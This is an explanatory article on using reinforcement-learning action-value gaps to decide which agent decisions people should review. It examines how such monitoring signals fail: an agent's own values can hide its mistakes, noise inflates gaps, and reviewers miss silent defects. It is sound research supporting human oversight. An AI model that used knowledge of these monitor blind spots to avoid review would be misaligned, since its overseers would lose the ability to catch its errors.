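# Using action-value gaps to decide which agent decisions people should review

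## What an action-value gap is, and what a reviewer needs to know

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Training also gives many of these programs a numerical estimate of how well each available action would turn out. The action-value gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these estimates at a given moment. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters a great deal, and a small one suggests that almost any action will do. People cannot watch every decision of a program that makes thousands of them, so several researchers have proposed using the gap, or a similar number, to choose which decisions people should review. Whether this is a good use of reviewers' attention depends on how much of the information they need the gap can provide.

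### Agents, rewards and action values

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each step, the agent observes the state, or current situation, of its environment and takes an action. The action changes the state, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

In the video game Pong, for example, two paddles knock a ball back and forth across a screen. The state is the position of the paddles and the position and direction of the ball, and the actions are to move the paddle up, move it down or leave it where it is. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) describes a version in which the agent receives +1 when it scores a point and −1 when its opponent does. Most steps bring no reward, so the agent needs a way to judge a move long before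 the point is decided.

Two more ideas supply it. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state; it may be a fixed choice or a set of probabilities. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The total that the agent tries to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.61 today.

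The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The agent can store these values in a table if the problem is very small. For larger problems it has to approximate them, now usually with a neural network, and the approximation can be wrong.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the ball is at the far side of the screen, it may not matter whether the paddle goes up or down, because the agent has plenty of time to undo a bad move. With invented figures, the action values might be 0.50 for up, 0.51 for staying put and 0.50 for down, which gives a gap of 0.01. When the ball is about to arrive just above the paddle, the same actions might be worth 0.55, −0.80 and −0.90. The gap is then 1.45, and a wrong move loses the point.

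### The proposal

In symbols, the gap in a state s is

gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

with the maximum and minimum taken over the actions available there. Other formulas compare the best action with the average one, or use the variance; they share the same idea.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, made early use of the action-value gap to ration advice from one agent to another. A trained agent, the teacher, could advise a learning agent only a fixed number of times. They reasoned that the teacher should save its advice for the tense moments in a game. They measured a state's importance by the gap in the teacher's action values and let the teacher advise only when the gap passed a threshold.

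Human oversight uses the same calculation, with a person in place of the teacher. Grushin and colleagues imagine a team in charge of several drones or self-driving trucks. The team would attend to a vehicle when a wrong action could do real damage and otherwise do other work. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side, but if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car must slow down at once. They call the second situation a critical state, and propose showing people how a robot acts in such states so that they can judge when to take over.

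The scheme saves effort only if critical states are rare, as they seem to be in many tasks. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model that repairs software over many steps. Deciding whether a bug is in the parser or the optimizer affects everything the agent does next. Once it has decided to inspect the test failures, it makes little difference whether it runs the full set of tests or only the failing one. *CARL* (2025) measured the effect of single actions in another language-model agent. It varied only the action at a given state, let the agent continue in a fixed way afterwards, and recorded how widely the final reward varied. The standard deviation exceeded 0.4 in around 10% of states. If reviewers could identify those states with little effort, they could watch the rest much less closely.

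Checking only an agent's finished work often comes too late, although it would be simpler. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents can take actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and that checking only the output does not reliably catch their errors. A signal that a monitor can compute while the agent is still running would therefore be useful.

### Stakes, error and correction

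The proposal moves quickly from the claim that a choice matters to the claim that a person should check it. The second claim also depends on whether the agent is likely to get the choice wrong and whether the person would correct the mistake.

The action-value gap is meant to estimate the stakes of a state, which are how much the outcome depends on the agent's choice of action. A state can be dangerous and still have low stakes in this sense. If the Pong ball is already out of the paddle's reach, the agent is about to lose the point, but every action has the same poor value, so the gap is close to zero. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes the same situation in driving, where all the actions may have similar values when a collision is imminent because none of them changes much. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a state is safe, since it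 may also mean that it is too late for any action to help.

The error probability is the chance that the agent will choose badly in a given state. Torrey and Taylor saw that it can be low even when the stakes are high, so a teacher that saves its advice for important states still wastes some of it where the student would have acted correctly. They therefore tested a variant called mistake correcting, in which the student announces its intended action and the teacher intervenes only if the state is important and the action differs from the teacher's own choice. They treated this as an upper bound on what the teacher could achieve, since it requires knowing what the student is about to do.

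Torrey and Taylor credit the gap formula to an earlier researcher, Clouse, who used it to approximate a learner's *confidence* in a state. They treat a large gap as a reason to help the agent, whereas Clouse's interpretation implies leaving it alone. They could justify the change because they computed the gap from the fully trained teacher's values, not the student's partly learned ones. That justification doesn't apply to a monitor that computes the gap from the values of the agent under review, which is closer to Clouse's case.

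Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at random, but favors the better one by odds of e^G to 1, where G is the gap. (Some training methods reward randomness as well as task performance, and they produce policies of roughly this form.) The agent chooses the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e^G), so the expected loss from leaving it alone is G/(1 + e^G). That loss is 0.27 at a gap of 1, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, and falls to 0.03 at a gap of 5. Sending the decisions with the largest gaps to a human would therefore mean sending those that this agent almost never gets wrong. This result assumes that the agent's action values are correct. If they are mistaken, the agent can be wrong at any gap, however large.

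Huang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by sorting the states a robot may meet. If the person does not regard a state as critical, they have no reason to take control. If both the person and the robot's policy treat it as critical, and the person has already approved what the robot does in such states, the person should let it carry on. The person should take over when they regard the state as critical and the policy does not. Any flag based on the policy's own action values will tend to miss these states, because the gap is usually small when those values don't reflect the danger.

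The chance of correction is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision will notice the error and fix it. It may not be close to 1. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which participants missed small but impactful errors when they read the usual long display of the agent's steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. Reviewers also need enough time to act. If a flag goes up as the ball reaches the paddle, a human player can do nothing, however well that player understands the game.

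### The benefit of review

These quantities combine in a short formula. Let p be the error probability, L the loss if the agent does go wrong, q the chance that a reviewer corrects the error, and c the cost of the check in the same units as the loss. Without a check the expected loss is p × L. With one, an error survives only if the reviewer fails to correct it, so the expected loss is p × L × (1 − q), plus the cost c. Subtract the second from the first:

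benefit of review = p × L × q − c

A check is worth making when this number is positive. If people can make only a limited number of checks and each costs the same, they should check the decisions with the largest p × L × q.

Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, apply the same reasoning to when a language-model agent should ask a second model, rather than a person, for advice. They approximate the expected gain by multiplying the probability of an error, the chance that the advice corrects it, and the average improvement from a correction. In the notation used here, the agent should ask only when p exceeds c/(L × q). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a comparable rule for deciding whether a person should check a field that software has read from a document. That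 rule uses the error rate that remains after review, which can include mistakes the reviewer introduces.

Suppose the gap measures the loss perfectly in two states, X and Y. A wrong action would lose 100 in X and 5 in Y. The agent goes wrong one time in a thousand in X and one time in five in Y. The last column of the table assumes that each check itself causes a loss of 0.3.

| State | Loss if wrong (L) | Error probability (p) | Saved by a perfect check (q = 1) | Benefit after cost |
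|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Y | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

X's action-value gap is twenty times Y's, but checking Y brings ten times the benefit before costs, and checking X is a net loss after them. Y is still the better decision to check when the reviewer is mediocre, since someone who catches only half the errors there saves 0.5 per check, or 0.2 after the cost.

X looks like an even worse candidate for review if reviewers sometimes overrule good decisions, which the simple formula leaves out. The agent in X is right 999 times in 1,000, so nearly every check reviews a good action. If the reviewer wrongly overrules one good action in 500, at a loss of 100 each time, the expected loss is about 0.2 per check, twice what a perfect reviewer could save.

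The stakes still matter. At a cost of 0.3, a perfect check is worthwhile in X once the error probability exceeds 0.003, but in Y only once it exceeds 0.06. If X's true error rate were 0.02 instead of 0.001, reviewing X would be more valuable than reviewing Y. The gap alone would rank states correctly if p and q were about the same in every state, but that is an empirical assumption, and the two-action calculation above shows one ordinary way for it to fail. When nobody has a usable estimate of p, the gap is still a reasonable fallback, since it can at least identify states where a mistake would do harm.

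The gap is therefore at best an estimate of the loss L. Even with perfect action values, it is only an upper bound on that loss, because it compares the best available action with the worst, and the agent's likely mistake may be much milder. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where most actions would change very little but a sudden turn of the wheel could put the car into a wall. The gap there is large because of a swerve that a competent driver will almost never make.

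## Choosing and computing a gap score

The action-value gap measures how much value the agent would lose by making the worst possible mistake. Other gap scores are based on milder mistakes and can rank the same decisions differently. Suppose an agent has four actions in each of two states. In state A their values are 10, 9.8, 9.7 and −50, so three actions are good and one is disastrous. In state B they are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so only one action is good.

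| Score | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | max Q − min Q | How much would the worst action lose? | 60 | 10 |
| Best minus average | max Q − mean Q | How much would a random action lose on average? | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Variance | mean of (Q − mean Q)² | How widely do the values spread? | 671 | 18.75 |
| Best minus second best | max Q − second-highest Q | How much would the closest alternative lose? | 0.2 | 10 |

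Best minus second best puts B far ahead of A, while the other three scores put A first.

### The four formulas

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) call best minus worst the classic measure of a state's importance, but object that it does not distinguish states with one clearly superior action from states where several are nearly as good, which is the difference between B and A. They multiplied the gap by a second factor and tested whether the product could pick out an agent's best runs from a mixture of good and bad ones. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the five runs that ranked highest on the gap alone had an average reward of 117. A factor for how decisively the policy favors one action raised this only to 121, whereas a factor for closeness to the goal raised it to 207. But the goal factor is of doubtful use for oversight, because it favors states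 near success, and reviewers need to see states where the task could still fail.

Huang and colleagues subtract the average action value from the best one. An agent that picks an action uniformly at random gets the average value on average, so the score equals the expected loss from one random action. In A the four possible losses are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 60, which average 15.1. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which concerns agents that use tools over many turns, averages over a reference policy's actions instead of weighting every action equally. It also requires the values to vary among the actions that the current policy takes.

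Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derive the variance score from a question about uncertainty. The total reward R that follows a state varies partly because of the action taken there and partly because of what happens later. They define a state's importance as the variance that disappears, on average, once the action is known:

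Var(R | s) − average over a of Var(R | s, a) = variance over a of Q(s, a)

The right-hand side depends only on the action values, so it can be computed without estimating the full distribution of rewards. Karino and colleagues give every action equal probability and treat the top 10% of states as critical.

They tested the score as a guide for when a learning agent should try new actions and when it should use what it has already learned. In critical states, their agent took its highest-valued action with a probability of at least 95%. In a maze of 121 cells, the agent could cross a column of cliffs at only one point. The score was highest at that crossing, and the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route fell from 22,815 to 6,450. The method also earned more reward through the last 97.5% of training in Breakout, a bat-and-ball video game, and through the last 63% in Walker2d,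 a simulated walking task. In Breakout, the score was high when the bat had to move to meet the ball and low once a hit was certain.

So high variance seems to mark moments when a careless action would spoil an attempt. But Karino and colleagues treated a high score as a reason to follow the agent's preferred action. Their results don't show that a person should check that action.

Variance is in squared units of reward. Taking the square root fixes this and gives about 25.9 for A and 4.3 for B. Variance also cannot distinguish one good action among bad ones from one bad action among good ones. A state with values 10, 10, 10 and 0 has the same variance as B, 18.75, although a random action there loses 2.5 on average, compared with 7.5 in B.

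Best minus second best comes from a different line of research. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand asked why agents often perform almost perfectly while their action values are still far from correct. He analysed problems with two actions, where the "action gap" is the difference between their values; with more actions, the natural counterpart is best minus second best. Errors in the values reduce performance only if they change which action has the highest estimate. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, a wrong action can have the highest estimate only where the true gap is at most 2ε, so choosing it loses at most 2ε at that step. In an example with 500 states, the loss in performance shrank almost twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the error in the values. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its estimated gaps are accurate.

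### Matching the score to the likely mistake

Three of the four scores are special cases of one formula. Let e(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in the state. The expected loss from leaving it alone is

sum over a of e(a) × [max Q − Q(s, a)]

Three gap scores can be calculated by multiplying the probability of mistakenly choosing each action by the value lost relative to the best action, then adding the results. Best minus worst puts all the probability on the worst action, best minus second best puts it all on the runner-up, and best minus average spreads it evenly across the actions. Variance doesn't fit this formula because it measures distance from the average value rather than from the best action's value.

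Suppose the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, and its second, third and fourth choices 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the time. The expected loss is then about 0.08 in A and 1.0 in B, so B is a much better decision to review for this agent, although three of the four scores rank A higher. If the chance of the disastrous action in A rose to around 1.7%, A would have the larger expected loss.

The scores therefore suit different faults. Best minus average suits an agent that may act more or less at random, perhaps because a sensor has failed. Best minus worst is the cautious choice if an attacker could control the action. A competent agent whose values are slightly off is most likely to misrank its top few actions, and best minus second best gives the smallest loss from such a mistake.

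A larger gap between the top two actions makes a mistake more serious but less likely, as the earlier two-action calculation showed and *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) also argues. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) provides some evidence that mistakes are less likely when the gap is larger. It tested a critic, a model that estimates the chance of success from a given state, on 195 pairs of actions. The critic ordered 57% of the pairs correctly overall, but its accuracy rose from 53% in the lower half of its value gaps to 71% in the top quarter. The test determined the correct order from only three trial continuations per action, so some of the apparent errors may be noise. Even so, a reviewer could not assume that a large gap means the agent has chosen well.

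Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting the variance by the probability that the agent will take each action. The score then depends on how the agent behaves, but the weighting doesn't always raise it. In their empty-road example, the ordinary variance can be low even though the gap is large, and the weighted variance is lower still for a competent driver because the swerve gets almost no weight. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, the weighted variance is zero.

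### Why an agent's values cannot reveal its own mistake

It would be convenient if the action values could also show when the agent was wrong. The natural measure is regret, the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken. Many agents always take the action with the highest estimated value. Write Q̂ for the agent's estimates:

estimated regret = max Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, chosen action) = 0

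Regret computed from the agent's own value estimates is zero in every state, however bad the choice, because the agent chose the action by maximising those estimates. True regret uses the true action values, which the agent doesn't have.

Suppose that in A the agent wrongly values the disastrous action at 11 instead of −50. Its estimates are now 10, 9.8, 9.7 and 11, so it takes that action and loses 60. Its estimated regret is still zero, while best minus worst has fallen from 60 to 1.3 and best minus average from 15.1 to 0.9. The error therefore keeps all three scores low on a decision where review is most needed.

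Some networks build the identity into their structure. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a network that estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, then combines them. In one version, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out, the value of the highest-valued action always equals the value of the state, so its shortfall is always zero and only the actions the agent rejects can indicate the stakes. In a driving game, the advantage part of the network responded little to the image when the road was clear, and much more when a car was directly ahead.

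To detect a mistake, a monitor needs information from outside these estimates, such as a separately trained set of action values, a measured bound on the estimates' errors, or a person's judgment. By Farahmand's argument, if every estimate is known to be within ε of the true value and the top two differ by more than 2ε, the agent's choice is correct. Without a trustworthy ε, the gap can't be used to show that the choice is correct.

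### When only a policy is available

Some agents output probabilities for their actions but no action values. One substitute is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H(s) = − sum over a of π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when its entropy falls below a threshold, because the policy then puts most of its probability on a few actions.

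This rule depends on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards randomness. This encourages the agent to act randomly where the choice matters little and deliberately where it matters a lot. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly certain in every state, which would make every state look critical.

Even with suitable training, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can exploit features of its environment to raise its entropy. Their example is action clipping, where the environment replaces a command outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a car's steering can't go beyond 1, and the policy spreads its commands evenly between 1 and 3. Its entropy is high, yet the car turns as sharply as it can every time. A monitor that flagged low-entropy states would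 miss this one, even if turning the other way would cause a crash. Accurate action values would still show the difference between turning one way and the other.

For language-model agents, entropy can instead be higher in critical states. *CARL* found this in a sample of 294 states from an agent that answers questions by searching the web, and attributes it to the agent hesitating when several actions look plausible. But the result partly follows from how *CARL* measures criticality. It compares only actions the agent might take, so a state where the agent always does the same thing scores zero, even if that action is a serious mistake. *DiVeR* (2026) makes a similar assumption for robots. It samples several actions from the policy and treats large differences among their internal representations as a sign that the decision matters.

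Anyone using entropy must therefore decide whether to flag high or low values, and it is easy to get this wrong. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) had no action values to work with. It describes ranking states by negative entropy, which would put confident decisions first, but its formula is ordinary entropy, which would put them last.

For agents that output probabilities, Grushin and colleagues use another substitute, the largest log-probability minus the smallest. In an idealised maximum-entropy policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets how much the training rewards randomness, so this score equals the action-value gap divided by α. Differences in raw probability barely distinguish large gaps. With two actions and α = 1, gaps of 5 and 50 give probability differences of 0.987 and almost exactly 1, but log-probability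 differences of 5 and 50. For other policies, the score still measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but it has no fixed conversion into lost reward.

### Continuous actions

Steering is continuous, so there is no ready-made list of actions to compare. Huang and colleagues divided the range of steering changes into 200 evenly spaced values, and Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 random actions in each Walker2d state. The score depends on which actions are chosen. If one action in 200 loses 60 and the others lose nothing, best minus worst is still 60, but best minus average is only 0.3, and the variance is about 17.9, slightly below B's. Random sampling may also miss a rare disastrous action.

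Many of these actions are also ones that the agent would never take. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, compared scores on robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations. In a hammering task, both variance and best minus average missed the moment when the gripper lines up with the handle, where a slight error ruins the grasp. Both scores peaked later, during contact. The alternative that Ciftci and colleagues propose considers only small deviations from the demonstrated action a*:

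local score = Q(s, a*) − lowest Q(s, a* + δ), for deviations δ within a set limit

They find the harmful deviation by training a second program to make the robot fail. When they used each score to give critical states more weight in training, the average success rate over four simulated tasks was 61.5% with the local score, 49.2% with variance and 46.0% with best minus average. Weighting all states equally gave 48.5%. These results only test the scores in training, and the score that helps most there may not be the best for choosing which decisions people should review.

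Another of their experiments, on a cube-stacking task, bears more directly on the choice of score. They disturbed the robot at 5% of its steps. The harmful deviations reduced success by 13 percentage points when applied at high-scoring steps and by 6 at randomly chosen ones. Random noise within the same limit, applied at the high-scoring steps, reduced it by only 1 point. A score that averages over random actions would therefore miss states where one particular error is very harmful but random errors have almost no effect.

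Some actions have several parts, such as steering and braking at once. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) subtracts the lowest advantage from the highest for each part. In oversight, reviewers could use these scores to decide which part of the action to look at.

### Computing the values, and their units

If an agent estimates only the value of each state, a monitor can still compute action values by trying each action for one step and valuing the resulting state. Huang and colleagues mention this option, and *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* does it in a copy of the environment. Without a copy or a good simulator, the method is of little use for a live decision, because the monitor would have to take the actions to compare them.

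The gap also depends on who is assumed to act after the first action. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) bases its measure on optimal play from then on, while Karino and colleagues assume that the agent continues with its current policy. The second assumption is better for review, because an expert might easily recover from a mistake when this agent could not.

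Finally, a gap has the units of the reward used in training. Doubling every reward doubles the gap and quadruples the variance. The order of the states stays the same, but a fixed threshold flags more of them. Developers of game-playing agents often clip rewards, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, to make training more stable. Clipping can change the order too, because a mistake that loses 100 points in one step then looks no worse than one that loses a single point.

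The training method can change the gaps even when the rewards stay the same. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents ways of updating action values that are designed to widen the gap while preserving the optimal choice. A gap of 5 may therefore mean different things for two agents playing the same game.

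## How learned action values go wrong, and how to notice

Agents learn their action values from limited experience, so a gap score can be wrong even when its formula suits the purpose. How much an error matters depends on how people use the score. If a team can check 50 decisions a day, it only needs the right 50 at the top of its list, and tripling every gap would leave the list unchanged. A team that checks a decision whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking also needs the sizes of the gaps to be right.

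### Order and size

Gap estimates are calibrated if they match the true gaps on average, so that states with an estimated gap of 10, for example, have true gaps that average 10. The tripled gaps above are badly calibrated but still rank the states perfectly. Calibrated estimates can also be useless for ranking, as they would be if every state were given the average true gap across all states.

The obvious test of a predicted value is to wait and see how much reward the agent collects, which is slow in long tasks. A test proposed by van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looks only one step ahead. It groups together states with the same predicted value v and requires that, in each group,

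v = average of [r + γv(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. Learned values can fail this test and still be informative. The training data may come from an older environment or a different policy, or training may have stopped too early, and the values then have the wrong scale.

Van der Laan and Kallus correct the scale with a curve that converts each old prediction into a new one. One version, isotonic regression, can correct the sizes of predictions for use with a cost threshold, but it can't improve their ranking because it never reverses the order of two predictions. Their bound on the remaining error contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, so predictions that fail the one-step test by a small amount can have a large error in the long-run value.

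They call calibration a minimal requirement, because errors can cancel within a group. With gaps, the cancellation can hide everything that matters. Take four equally common states with two actions each:

| State | True values | Estimated values | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 15, 15 | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −5, −5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

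Actions estimated at 10 are worth 10 on average, and those estimated at 0 are worth 0 on average, so the action values are perfectly calibrated. Yet half the states have a large estimated gap, even though none of the choices matters. Anyone who needs calibrated gaps has to test the gaps directly.

Farahmand's analysis showed that good performance is weak evidence of accurate gaps. An agent that only maximises reward needs to rank the actions correctly within each state, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that an agent with a limit on costs must also avoid underestimating them. Reviewers need the gaps to be ranked correctly across states. Suppose an agent estimates its two actions at 1 and 0 in a state where they are really worth 100 and 0, and correctly estimates them at 5 and 0 in another. It chooses the better action in both states, but a reviewer who relies on the estimated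 gaps would prioritise the second state, even though the true gap is larger in the first.

### Noise widens the gap

Suppose several actions are equally good, so the true gap is zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate will usually have a positive error and the lowest a negative one, so the difference between them will be positive even though the true gap is zero. The table shows the average size of this false gap, with two other scores for comparison.

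| Number of equal actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 0.56σ | 1.13σ |
| 4 | 2.06σ | 1.03σ | 0.73σ |
| 10 | 3.08σ | 1.54σ | 0.54σ |
| 18 | 3.64σ | 1.82σ | 0.47σ |

Noise distorts the gap between the highest and lowest action values more than other gap measures, and the distortion grows with the number of actions. The Atari video games that researchers often use as tests have up to 18 actions.

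Noise inflates the estimated gap less as the true gap grows. With two actions, a true gap of σ produces an average estimate of 1.40σ, and a true gap of 3σ produces 3.02σ. Noise therefore brings the estimated gaps of unimportant states closer to those of important ones, while barely changing the estimates for the most important states.

If the noise is equally strong in every state, the order of the states stays the same on average. But the noise often varies, because agents have learned some states much better than others. In an unfamiliar state with σ = 2, ten equally good actions have an average estimated gap of 6.2, which ranks that state above a familiar one with a true gap of 5. A reviewer may still want to see the unfamiliar state, since the agent could easily go wrong there, but the reason would be the agent's unfamiliarity with the state, not the stakes.

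The calculation assumes independent errors. A single network usually produces all the estimates, so they may share some error, and any shared error cancels in the gap between two estimates. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the false gaps are half as large as in the table.

### Overestimated values

Noise also enters the values through training. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates the value of an action towards

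r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The maximum tends to select an action whose value is too high, and the update passes the excess back to the earlier action.

Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the update can be too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions (as recounted by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). With 18 actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.89. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that errors from any source can cause the bias, even if they average zero across the actions. They also found large overestimates in some Atari games in tests of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values from the screen. Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses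 the next action with the current network and values it with an older copy.

The older copy makes many of the same errors, so using it only partly fixes the problem. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the rewards the agent went on to collect, and found overestimation in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their alternative trains two sets of action values, each used to check the other, and it reduced the overestimation in 42 of the games. Giving each set its own network reduced it further, but often made the values too low.

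Overestimation distorts the gap only when it differs between actions, and it can differ because the bias depends on where an action leads. Suppose two actions are equally good, but one leads to a state with 18 equally good options and the other ends the game. Under the error pattern that Thrun and Schwartz assumed, the first action's value would be too high by 0.89 on average, and the second's would be correct. The learned values would then have a gap of about 0.89 where there should be none, and further updates could spread the error to earlier states.

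Developers have limited reason to remove such errors, because more accurate values don't always make a better player. In experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues, the version with separate networks overestimated least but scored lower than the versions with shared layers. Training the separate networks on separate data reduced the overestimates further but substantially harmed performance. A team that needs accurate gaps may have to train its own critic instead of using the agent's.

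### The actions an agent avoids

Comparing predictions with collected rewards tests only the actions the agent took. The gap also depends on the worst action, which a competent agent rarely takes. Many agents choose a random action with a small probability and their preferred action otherwise. If that probability is 1% and there are 18 actions, the agent tries each of the other actions about once in 1,800 visits to a state.

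An action's estimated value is poorly supported when the data contain few trials of that action in a given state. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a bound on the error of a one-step update that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. The bound is therefore 50 times as wide for an action with 4 trials as for one with 10,000. For an action with no trials, the paper substitutes a very large constant. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.99, this constant is at least 200, which is the whole range of possible values, so the bound excludes none of them.

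An agent that is still learning also corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. It tries actions it overvalues and learns from returns that are lower than it predicted, but it avoids actions it undervalues and so gets little evidence of its mistake. The lowest action value therefore tends to be an underestimate, which exaggerates the gap.

Neural networks can also make gaps too small, because they estimate the values of untried actions from similar cases and may miss the difference between the actions. *Digi-Q* (2025) trained critics for agents that operate a device through its screen. One version gave almost the same value to every action in a state, so its gaps nearly vanished. Another distinguished some actions but missed finer differences, such as clicks at different positions on the screen. So reviewers can't assume that gaps based on untried actions err on the side of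 caution.

Agents can also forget dangers they once knew. They commonly learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Once an agent avoids disasters, safe experience fills the buffer and the network stops training on the disasters. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that DQN agents in simple problems kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they kept learning. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action continued to vary between one in a billion and three in ten after it had mastered Pong.

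Lipton and colleagues store dangerous states separately and train a second network to predict the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also stores unsafe experience separately, partly to maintain calibration and reduce missed dangers. But Lipton and colleagues draw half their training examples from each store, which can inflate the predicted chances. If 1% of states are dangerous, a network trained on this mixture will predict a chance of about 50% for a state whose true chance is 1%. The ranking of states doesn't change, and a developer who knows the true proportion can convert the predictions back.

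### Training methods that change the gap

Advantage learning, one of the gap-widening rules in *Increasing the Action Gap*, lowers each rejected action's value at every update by a fraction α of its current gap from the best action's value. If a table stores the values exactly, the gaps settle at 1/(1 − α) times their true size. With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times its true size, so a cost threshold no longer works, but the ranking by gap stays the same.

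Another rule in the same work can also change the ranking, because it widens the distance more for actions that are likely to leave the agent in the same state. If an action does so half the time and γ is 0.99, its distance from the best action almost doubles, while an action that always changes the state keeps its true distance. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) argues that widening gaps blindly can slow learning, and it adapts the amount of widening instead of multiplying every gap by the same number.

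A wide gap doesn't necessarily mean the values are poor. When *Increasing the Action Gap* compared agents on one recorded episode of Space Invaders, its rules produced much larger gaps between the best and second-best actions than DQN did, as well as lower and more realistic estimates of total reward.

Kumar and colleagues' method poses a greater problem for review. It trains agents on a fixed set of past data, without letting them try new actions. Such an agent might choose an unfamiliar action only because it overvalues that action, so the method penalizes actions that are rare in the data by lowering their values. Kumar and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty exaggerates the gap in value between familiar and unfamiliar actions.

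Suppose two actions are equally good and the method penalises both with the same weight. If the values are stored in a table, one round of the update creates a false gap that depends only on the penalty strength, α, and how often each action appears in the data. The gap is zero for an even split, 4.4α for a 90–10 split and 49.5α for a 99–1 split. Reviewers would therefore see the largest gaps where the people who supplied the data most consistently chose one action, whether or not the choice mattered.

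Safety critics, which estimate future harm instead of reward, have a similar weakness. Designers often bias them towards caution. For example, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four cost critics' estimates, so that one low estimate can't make a dangerous action look safe. But Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that such caution often inflates the estimates or shrinks the differences between them.

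Bethell and colleagues compared critics' maps of danger with the true map in a simulated driving task. A cautious critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones better than an ordinary critic, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09. It was much worse at showing how danger changed from place to place, with an error of 1.95 against 0.58. A gap score depends on those changes, so a critic could separate safe areas from unsafe ones and still misrank the decisions inside a dangerous area. Applying the caution mainly where the critic was uncertain and the predicted cost was high reduced the error of 1.95 to 0.10.

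### When an agent unlearns which states are critical

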